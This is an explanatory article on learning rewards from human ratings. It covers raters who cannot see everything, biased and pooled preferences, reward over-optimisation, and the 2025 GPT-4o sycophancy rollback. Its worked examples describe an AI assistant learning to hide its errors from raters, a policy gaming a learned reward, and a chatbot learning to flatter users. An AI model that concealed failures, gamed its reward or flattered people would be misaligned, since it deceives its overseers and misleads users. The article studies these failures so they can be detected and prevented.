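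It is still unclear why people change their behavior when training AI. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautioned that the task may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for the consequences. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) supports this explanation with three later experiments. Participants rejected unfair offers even though deliberately accepting them would have earned them more, both at the time and later, which suggests that they relied on intuition. If participants did want a fairer AI, their altered answers may be a better guide than their ordinary choices to how it should behave, but a worse guide to what they would accept for themselves.

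## Raters who lack information, and learners who do not know their raters

Raters who have been trained on which question to answer can still misjudge behavior they can't fully see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters honestly believed it was holding the ball and approved.

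### Failures that leave no trace

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training does with answers from raters who lack information. In its main example, a software assistant has two tasks. The first always succeeds and is worth 1. The second is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. Raters see only a log. The assistant can switch off error messages before it starts the second task, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace. A hidden failure is worth −6, because raters would mind it slightly more than an open one. The assistant can also stop after the first task, which produces the same log as a hidden failure.

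Raters who see this log have to guess what it means. If they think both explanations are equally likely, they value it at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. The table assumes that the second task succeeds half the time.

| Behaviour | True expected reward | Expected reward as raters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the second task openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries it with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |
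| Stops after the first task | 1 | −2 |

A learning algorithm that ignores what raters can't see will fit the last column, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. This changes only if raters are more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. In general, if hiding a failure makes it worse by r, the probability they assign to a hidden failure must exceed 5 / (5 + r), which falls as raters mind hiding more. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) gives a general condition: a worse policy can look best only if the raters' error in its favour outweighs its loss in true reward. Here the error is 1.5 and the loss is 0.5.

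Raters' suspicion can also cause harm. If the second task succeeds only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the first, because trying the second openly is worth −2.5 on average. But raters who are 90% sure that silence hides a failure value the silent log at −4.4, so the assistant learns to attempt the second task openly to show that it isn't hiding a failure. More trusting raters don't solve this, because they always rate a hidden attempt higher on average than stopping. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, while a success is visible.

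Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy looks better than the truly best one and raters overestimate it by more on average. In the second, *overjustification*, the policy gives up true reward so that raters underestimate it less. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, any worse policy that training prefers to the best one must show at least one of these problems. The result also covers DPO, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent them.

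Overjustification can also take the form of too much reporting. In another of their examples, the second task is worth 5 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, with even odds. The log normally shows only failures. A detailed report would also show successes, but it lowers the value of a success by 1 because raters don't want to read it. Working quietly has the highest average value, at 2, against 1.5 for working with a detailed report and 0 for not trying. But in the log, a quiet success looks the same as not trying. Raters who are 90% sure that silence means success value it at 4.5, so the assistant learns to do nothing. If they are only 10% sure, they value silence at 0.5, and the assistant learns to write detailed reports. Whatever raters believe, working quietly never looks best to them, because they see its failures but can't tell its successes from not trying.

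### When the true reward is still recoverable

A learner that knows what raters believe can sometimes correct for those beliefs. In the reporting example, suppose the learner knows that raters think silence has a 10% chance of meaning success. Their answers show that they value silence at 0.5, and other comparisons show that not trying is worth 0. The learner can then correctly infer that success is worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

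The same method fails in the example with hidden errors, because a success looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. If raters think the two cases are equally likely, the learner could add 100 to the reward for either case and subtract 100 from the other without changing any predicted answer. Adding the 100 to the case with error messages switched off would reward the assistant for hiding its errors.

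Lang and colleagues prove when recovery is possible. Let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards into the returns of complete runs, and let B be the matrix that averages those returns over the runs a rater thinks could lie behind each observation. With unlimited answers that follow the logistic formula, the true returns are recoverable up to a harmless constant exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

This means that any change in the rewards that alters the returns of some runs also alters the rater's expected return for at least one observation.

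The researchers tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. The ordinary method learned the wrong policy in all four. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the answers had left the reward ambiguous. They also proved that if the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. The learner can also be wrong about what it can't fully observe. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that such mistakes add to the error that limited data causes in the learned reward.

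In practice, nobody can list the probability a person gives to every possible run. Lang and Forré therefore describe a belief as a set of features, such as "the ball was grasped", each with a strength. If the learner knows that raters thought the hand had grasped the ball, it can attribute their approval to grasping. This works if the raters' beliefs are varied enough that the features of every real run can be written as a weighted sum of the feature sets raters believed they saw. A rater who never suspects a hidden error, for example, gives no information about how much they mind one.

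Nobody knows exactly which features a person uses. Lang and Forré suggest using features from the internal representations of a large AI model. These wouldn't have to match the person's features, as long as a linear formula could translate one set into the other in a way that fits the person's beliefs. This is still a theoretical proposal.

The analysis assumes that raters add up rewards. Judging by regret instead would help in the example with hidden errors when the odds are even. Trying openly is then the best decision, with a regret of 0, compared with 0.5 for hiding errors and 2.5 for stopping. A visible failure proves that the assistant tried openly, so raters see no regret in it. A silent log means the assistant either hid its errors or stopped, and both are mistakes. The honest assistant therefore looks best however trusting the raters are.

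Regret-based models work only if raters know the odds and don't penalize good decisions that turn out badly, but the tunnel experiment gave little evidence that people ignore luck. These models also leave agents with an incentive to write detailed reports, because raters who assume an agent that reports nothing did nothing will still judge an unreported success to be a bad decision.

### A shortcut the rater does not know

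Raters can also see everything in a clip and still be wrong about what could happen next. The regret model is vulnerable to this because it assumes that raters recognise good decisions.

Suppose the corridor again has a second exit behind cell 4. The exit is on the learner's map, but the rater thinks the wall is still there, and no clip shows anyone using the exit. The learner knows that each ordinary step has a penalty of 1 and has to infer the penalty for using the exit from the rater's answers. The table compares a step from cell 3 to cell 2, toward the old goal, with a step from cell 3 to cell 4, toward the exit.

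| | Rater's belief: a wall | Exit with its true price of 1 | Exit with a price of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of cell 4 | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Value of cell 3 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Regret of the step to cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret of the step to cell 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of preferring the step to cell 2 | 88% | 27% | 88% |

The rater prefers the step to cell 2 in 88% of comparisons. A learner that assumes the rater knows the map can explain this only with a penalty of at least 4 for the exit. It therefore wrongly concludes that the rater dislikes the exit, and more answers would only make it more confident. The trained walker then goes to the old goal even from cell 4.

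Marklund and Van Roy give the general argument. The rater works out optimal advantages in the world as they believe it to be, and the learner looks for a reward that produces the same advantages in the real world. The learner therefore treats the effects of the rater's beliefs as preferences, and the best policy for the resulting reward is the one that would be best if those beliefs were true.

They propose a preference model based on the *bootstrapped return*:

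bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end state),

where V is the rater's own estimate of future reward, whether or not it is accurate. The learner fits the reward and V as separate functions and doesn't require V to agree with its map. In the corridor, it can learn a reward of −1 per step, with V at −2 for cell 2 and −4 for cell 4. The two steps then score −3 and −5, which again gives a probability of 88%. The learner now discards V and plans with the reward on its own map. If it gives the exit the same price as any other step, it uses the shortcut. The −4 records what the rater believed about cell 4 and no longer counts as a dislike of the exit.

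Clips that end in the same place help separate the reward from V. When a walk from cell 3 to cell 2 is compared with a longer one from cell 4 to cell 2, V cancels, and only the rewards of −1 and −2 remain. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method recovers the rater's goals if a reward function can express those goals and the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it.

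They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One rater wrongly believed that a robot leaving one side of the grid would reappear on the other. The two gave different answers, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 cells. That test left out pairs of paths that ended in the same cell. Learning was faster when the method used only those pairs.

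But Marklund and Van Roy show that bootstrapped return also fails if raters judge by optimal advantage and have wrong beliefs, so whether it works depends on how people judge. In the delivery study, people fell between the regret and bootstrapped return models. They gave the start value about half the weight that regret does, while bootstrapped return gives it none.

### How defenders of regret can reply

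Defenders of regret can argue that the problem in the corridor comes from calculating state values on the learner's map instead of learning the rater's estimates of them. Marklund and Van Roy note that their model could cover the version of regret that does not correct for luck if it also included a fitted number for the start state.

This works in the corridor if a clip shows someone using the exit. A rater who expected a total of −4 from cell 4 sees the walker finish for −1, so the step scores −1 + 0 + 4 = +3. A step from cell 3 to cell 4 still scores −2. With these scores as rewards, the route from cell 3 through the exit totals +1 and the route to the old goal totals 0, so a planner that knows the map takes the exit. The rater's mistaken values don't change the planner's choice because they cancel along each route, as in any potential shaping.

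The reply doesn't hold for an agent that only picks the highest-scoring action in each state, which would still turn away from the exit in cell 3. It also requires the rater to give credit for what actually happened. A rater who judged the decision by their earlier beliefs would treat the step from cell 4 as walking into a wall and score it −1.

Another reply is to change the assumption about what raters expect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under whatever policy the rater imagines the agent will follow. Bradley Knox and Scott Niekum worked on both this paper and the original regret model.

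Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an imperfect one may fall off. Suppose the cliff road is worth +1 if the car drives well and −1 if it doesn't, while the safe road is worth 0. A rater who assumes perfect driving values the cliff road at 1. If the trained car drives badly 60% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2 on average, and the rater has recommended the wrong road. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that it is often better for raters not to assume that the agent will act optimally. In a study with people, they also found that simple interventions could change beliefs about an agent's abilities, and that this changed which behaviour people preferred.

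Developers could therefore tell raters what the agent can do, just as they could tell them about the exit. But developers can only pass on what they know, and as Marklund and Van Roy point out, one reason to build AI systems is to make good decisions where people can't.

### Preparation mistaken for the goal

Going back to partial return would not be safer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies raters who take the future into account and a learner that assumes they only add up rewards. If raters compare single steps from the same state and the learned reward depends only on the state, the learner learns the state values, plus a constant, instead of the rewards, and so rewards states for what they lead to.

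A task with three states shows why this matters. An agent waits an average of 100 steps for an opportunity, with no reward or penalty. It then spends one step preparing, with a penalty of 1, and collects a prize of 100 on the next step before it has to wait again. It can also keep preparing forever. If it collects the prize each time, it earns a net reward of 99 over an average of 102 steps, or 0.97 per step.

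Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives preparing a reward of 5 instead of −1, because raters know that preparing leads to the prize. Preparing forever then earns a learned reward of 5 per step, while collecting prizes earns 105 / 102, or 1.03. The agent therefore prepares forever and gets a true average reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of value and reward has this effect if the prize is large enough and rare enough.

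Reading the answers as regret avoids the trap, as long as raters understand the task and look ahead correctly. Preparing for another step has an optimal advantage of −1.97, because it gives a reward of −1 and uses up a step that is otherwise worth 0.97 on average. Going on to the prize has an advantage of 0. But reading answers as regret can do harm when raters are wrong about what is possible and the learner assumes they are right.

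### One score for people who want different things

Even well-informed raters can mislead a learner that treats them as one person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is.

They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can either mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, or leave it out. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, so they lose 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20% gain 20 each. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But if everyone picks the reply they prefer, 80% of the choices favour leaving it out. The fitted reward for that reply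 is then higher by log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

The result is the same when answers are noisy. Under the logistic formula, 27% of the high-income users and nearly all the low-income users would pick the reply that mentions the grant, but that is still only about 42% of all users. If each person answered many questions, the learner could estimate what each one wants. But *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that in practice users are unlabelled and may give only one comparison each, so the learner can't sort them into groups and learn a reward for each.

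With more than two options, the result can differ even from what most people want, as the example below shows. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the learned reward ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, the points system from the earlier example of a model with three strategies. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the link between fitted scores and the Borda count already appears in Zermelo's work on chess ratings.

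| | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Reply B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Reply C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Reply A has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B gets the highest learned reward because everyone prefers it to C.

The majority could change this by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's average share would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A in first place at 60%. Raters who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport what they want.

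Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling raters still ranks options by their average value if raters' departures from the average are random, independent and equally spread for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. The grant example does not meet these conditions because the same people always gain or lose from the information. Average value is also not always the right standard, because it gives more weight to extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

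In the grant example, both replies answer the same question, so each person's regret ranks them the same way as reward does, and switching to a regret model changes nothing. In longer tasks, pooling raters also undermines the proof that regret determines the best policies. The proof relies on every state having an action with zero regret, but when raters want different things, there may be no action that all of them consider best.

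### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the reply or judge it by different standards.

The researchers tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models received no information about which standard applied. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the researchers measured how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. For ordinary prompts, they measured how often its scores matched raters' judgments about which reply was more helpful.

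| Training data and scoring method | Scores the harmful reply higher | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each reply near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises replies that do well by one standard and badly by the other. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

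This kind of caution works when one of the standards is safety. It wouldn't solve the problem in the grant example, because the answers show that people disagree but not that one group has 20 times as much at stake. A developer would have to look at the disputed replies to find out why people disagree, as the researchers also recommend.

Knowing who the raters are matters even more when they choose what to ask. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their judgements could learn that specialised questions call for technical language, although a patient asking the same question might want a plain answer. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this if few patients ask such questions. The developer would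 need to assign prompts to raters at random, or record what kind of user made each judgement and have every kind judge a wide range of prompts.

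## A ChatGPT update that learned to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' ratings of replies to their own prompts. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*.

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put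 ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

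OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply's combined score is 0.4 higher. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.2 higher, although neither signal has changed its scores.

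OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the model because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was badly suited to catching the fault because its measures (thumbs ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use) captured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. Casper and colleagues had warned of this weakness in 2023.

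OpenAI knows what it changed and what it tested, but it is much less sure of the cause.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI makes it |
|---|---|
| The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic | States it as fact |
| Training included a new signal from thumbs ratings | States it as fact |
| The release process did not test for sycophancy | States it as fact |
| The changes tipped the balance in combination | "Early assessment" that they "may have" |
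| They weakened the primary reward signal | Believes it |
| User feedback amplified the shift | Considers it likely |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Has seen it in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Neither account reports a training run that removed only the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious way to measure its contribution. The accounts also differ slightly on how new this feedback was. The first describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, while the second describes them as an additional signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood this to be the company's first reward of its kind and thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

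### Features that accompany approval

A reward model learns from whatever accompanied approval in its data. If better answers tend to be longer, the model can fit most of the ratings by scoring answers by their length. Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut*, and it fails when an answer is long but bad.

Shortcuts are hard to avoid because they help predict what people choose. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) fitted ten language models to a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none reached 0.74 from the text alone. With four simple measurements added (length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt), the best reached 0.84. A fitting procedure that only minimises prediction error will therefore use such features.

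Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when two features that usually occur together no longer do. They took responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined a true reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then built training sets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. They tested on new examples with the same correlation as the training set and on examples with a negative correlation.

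| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem is barely visible on the ordinary test, where accuracy (middle column) falls by less than two points, while accuracy in the last column falls by almost seven. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get by using the data as is. Enough data would eventually distinguish these two features because they are never perfectly correlated, unlike the goals that remain undetermined even with unlimited comparisons.

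Ratings from people who write their own prompts make this harder. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated some users who cared about helpfulness and others who cared about harmlessness. When each group supplied only its own kind of prompt, three reward models scored just below 55% at predicting what a group would prefer on the other kind. Discouraging the model from encoding the type of prompt helped when the training data contained some mixed cases, but not when it contained none.

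In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) tried to remove several shortcuts at once with a method called PRISM. It first measures features of each response. A program counts the characters and measures the variety of words, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. PRISM then changes the usual loss in two ways.

1. It demands a larger gap in reward when two responses have similar features. Pairs in which a shortcut can't explain the choice therefore count for more.
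2. It adds a penalty that grows with the squared correlation between the reward and each feature.

(The features also include helpfulness, which is odd, since a chatbot's reward should follow helpfulness.)

Ye and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on eight public datasets. On the benchmark RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 87.0% for the best competing method. The ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with any of the three.

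But on the hardest pairs in a second benchmark, RM-Bench, PRISM picked the better response only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. One competing model scored 53.0%. A reward can be uncorrelated with sycophancy on average and still be wrong in particular cases, because agreeing with users is right when they are right. Ye and colleagues also used PRISM to train chatbots and select their replies. This raised win rates, but they reported the replies' length, not their sycophancy.

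### When harder selection finds the flattery

A small fault in a reward model may do no harm until a developer trains another model to maximise the reward. Suppose a chatbot writes three kinds of reply, and the learned reward for each is its true quality plus the amount of flattery it contains.

| Reply | Share of replies | True quality | Flattery | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
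| Careful | 10% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gushing | 1% | −2 | 6 | 4 |

The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-N* selection, which means having the chatbot write N replies and keeping the one with the highest learned reward. A larger N means stronger optimisation.

| Replies to choose from | Average learned reward | Average true quality | Gushing replies chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1% |
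| 5 | 1.37 | 1.08 | 5% |
| 20 | 2.89 | 1.80 | 18% |
| 100 | 3.63 | −0.17 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | −2.00 | Nearly 100% |

At first, selection mostly replaces plain replies with careful ones, so quality rises along with the learned reward. Once nearly every batch contains a careful reply, selection mainly replaces careful replies with gushing ones. Flattery increases from the start, even while quality is improving. A developer who watches only the learned reward sees steady progress throughout.

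The outcome depends on which kind of reply scores highest. If gushing replies scored 2.9 instead of 4, stronger selection would lead to careful replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses the general case, in which the learned reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature. As training becomes more aggressive, the spurious feature can become the main factor in which replies are chosen, especially if it was correlated with quality in the training data but no longer is after release.

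The classic measurement of this pattern comes from the 2022 experiments with a "gold" reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and then declined. If d is that square root, the curve for reinforcement learning is

gain in gold reward = d × (a − b log d),

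where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

The curve also appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

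### Which prompts make a model more sycophantic

The rise and fall of a gold reward doesn't explain why training would increase sycophancy in particular. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for it. They consider prompts that contain a false belief, and training that maximises reward with a penalty for departing from the starting model. If a share p of the starting model's replies agrees with the belief, training changes that share by

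p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z.

M₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over agreeing replies, M₀ is the same average over correcting replies, Z is the average over all replies, and β is the strength of the optimisation. Agreement increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. Under weak optimisation, this happens when agreeing replies have the higher average reward, but under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough. Because of the factor p × (1 − p), a model that almost never accepts the false belief has little agreement to amplify.

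In the example, with β = 1, M₁ is 54.6, M₀ is 2.9 and Z is 3.4, so by the same formula the share of gushing replies grows from 1% to about 16%.

Under the logistic formula, the gap in reward depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one. Raters can therefore lean toward agreement in most pairs without agreement earning the higher reward. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher for correction.

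Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

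The researchers then applied best-of-N selection. Choosing among more replies made the output more sycophantic on prompts where the reward models scored agreement higher, but less sycophantic on the majority of prompts, where they scored the truth higher. This supports the theory, and it also means that optimisation isn't harmful in itself.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because someone who holds a misconception may prefer an answer that repeats it. ChatGPT users who give thumbs ratings are rating replies to their own prompts. But the conjecture is untested, and OpenAI's accounts don't contain the data to test it.

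### Why a low error rate is not enough

The learned reward in the example looks excellent by the usual standard, ranking the worse reply higher in less than 2% of pairs of replies drawn at random from the starting model. Yet the policy that maximises this reward always gushes. Its true quality is −2 when it could have been 3, so its policy regret is 5.

Rarer gushing would make the error rate look even better. If only one reply in a million gushed, the reward would misrank about two pairs in a million, and full optimisation would still end with a policy regret of 5. The error rate is an average over what the starting model writes, but policy regret depends on what the trained model writes. Training moves the model toward exactly those replies that the data hardly covered. (Finding a one-in-a-million reply takes a great deal of selection, which is why modest optimisation is often safe.)

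Fluri, Lang and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a low enough error guarantees low policy regret for a given data distribution, but that no single error rate is low enough for every distribution. In the original version of the example, any error rate below 0.2% would ensure that careful replies score highest, because misranking the pairs of careful and gushing replies alone causes that much error. In the one-in-a-million version, the error would have to be below about 0.00002%. A developer who doesn't know how rare the worst replies are can't tell how low the error rate needs to be.

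*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that no limit on regret can hold for all problems if it is based on the pairwise error rate and a particular measure of how far the model has moved (its divergence). It also proves that ranking errors and numerical errors are different. If most replies are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can scramble the ranking. A reward model can also rank replies perfectly and still give scores that are far off.

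### Remedies and their limits

OpenAI responded to the April update largely by improving its checks. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Researchers have tried to make the reward itself harder to exploit.

One way to reduce over-optimisation is to combine several reward models into an *ensemble*. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this worked, and worked better when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. The ensembles didn't eliminate over-optimisation because all the models sometimes made the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that cautious ways of combining scores help most when the labels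 are noisy.

Combining several reward models doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. If four of five models give a gushing reply 4 and the fifth correctly gives it −2, the average is 2.8, and the careful reply wins with 3. If all five give it 4, neither the average nor the lowest score reveals the error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, training converges on the best policy for the members' average reward, including any bias they share. Reward models fitted to the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably all overrate flattery.

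Another approach uses a penalty to limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. In the example, β = 1 gives an average true quality of 1.43, close to the best setting's 1.48. With β = 4, gushing replies make up 85% of the output and quality falls to −1.23. The penalty helps if the developer chooses the right strength, but that requires a measure of true quality. Even the best setting achieves only half the quality of always writing careful replies.

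The 2024 work on DPO-like methods also found that models with a tighter limit on drift relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length didn't eliminate over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted penalty. It lowers the reward for agreeing with a false belief just enough that training doesn't make agreement more common. In the example with β = 1, a penalty of 2.93 on gushing replies would hold them at 1% and raise average quality from 1.43 to 2.04. But the developer needs a program that can detect agreement, which is hard because users often only hint at their beliefs. Using an imperfect detector may train the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also does not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had, and the researchers have not tested it in a full training run.

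A developer can also repair a reward after seeing the behavior it produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a reward that a person wrote by hand. One example rewards cars for high average speed, which can lead them to block motorway on-ramps. The method repeats four steps.

1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
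2. It pairs that policy's behaviour with the behaviour of a known reference policy.
3. A rater picks the better one in each pair.
4. It fits a correction to the original reward and starts again.

The method is designed to leave the original reward unchanged when it ranks a pair of behaviours correctly. When the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one, on the assumption that most faulty rewards are too high for some behaviour. On a set of tasks known for exploitable rewards, it matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons.

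This procedure collects comparisons of what the optimised policy actually does, which is the right place to look for errors. But in these experiments, a program supplied preferences based on the true reward. People who enjoy flattery would approve of the gushing replies again in step 3, so the procedure would not correct the flattery.

It is unclear how much of the problem remains in the frontier models of late 2026. Shapira and colleagues write that sycophancy can persist in frontier systems, but the work they cite for this is from 2025. Their own measurements used public reward models, which may differ a good deal from those leading companies use.

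### Reading the approval as regret

Suppose 70% of users prefer praise for a weak business plan to honest criticism of it. The log-odds of that preference are 0.85, so an ordinary reward model scores the praise 0.85 higher. Under a regret model, the criticism falls 0.85 further short of the best possible reply than the praise does. A chatbot trained on either model learns to praise the plan.

The two readings agree because both replies answer the same message and each completes the task, so the value of the starting point cancels out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this happens for any such pair in which chance plays no part.

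A thumbs rating is slightly different because it judges one reply without an alternative. A user who judged by regret would give a thumbs-up to a reply that came close to the best one possible, so the value of the message would affect the rating. But that value would shift the scores of all replies to the message by the same amount, so their order would not change.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A regret model could correct this only if users foresaw the later consequences of a reply, since their judgements of regret can't include consequences they don't foresee. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan, then loses money on it, judged the reply without the relevant information, like the raters who couldn't see what the software assistant had hidden. A regret model would take that thumbs-up as evidence that praise was nearly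 the best reply available. If the user had foreseen the loss and given a thumbs-down, an ordinary reward model could have learned from it just as well.
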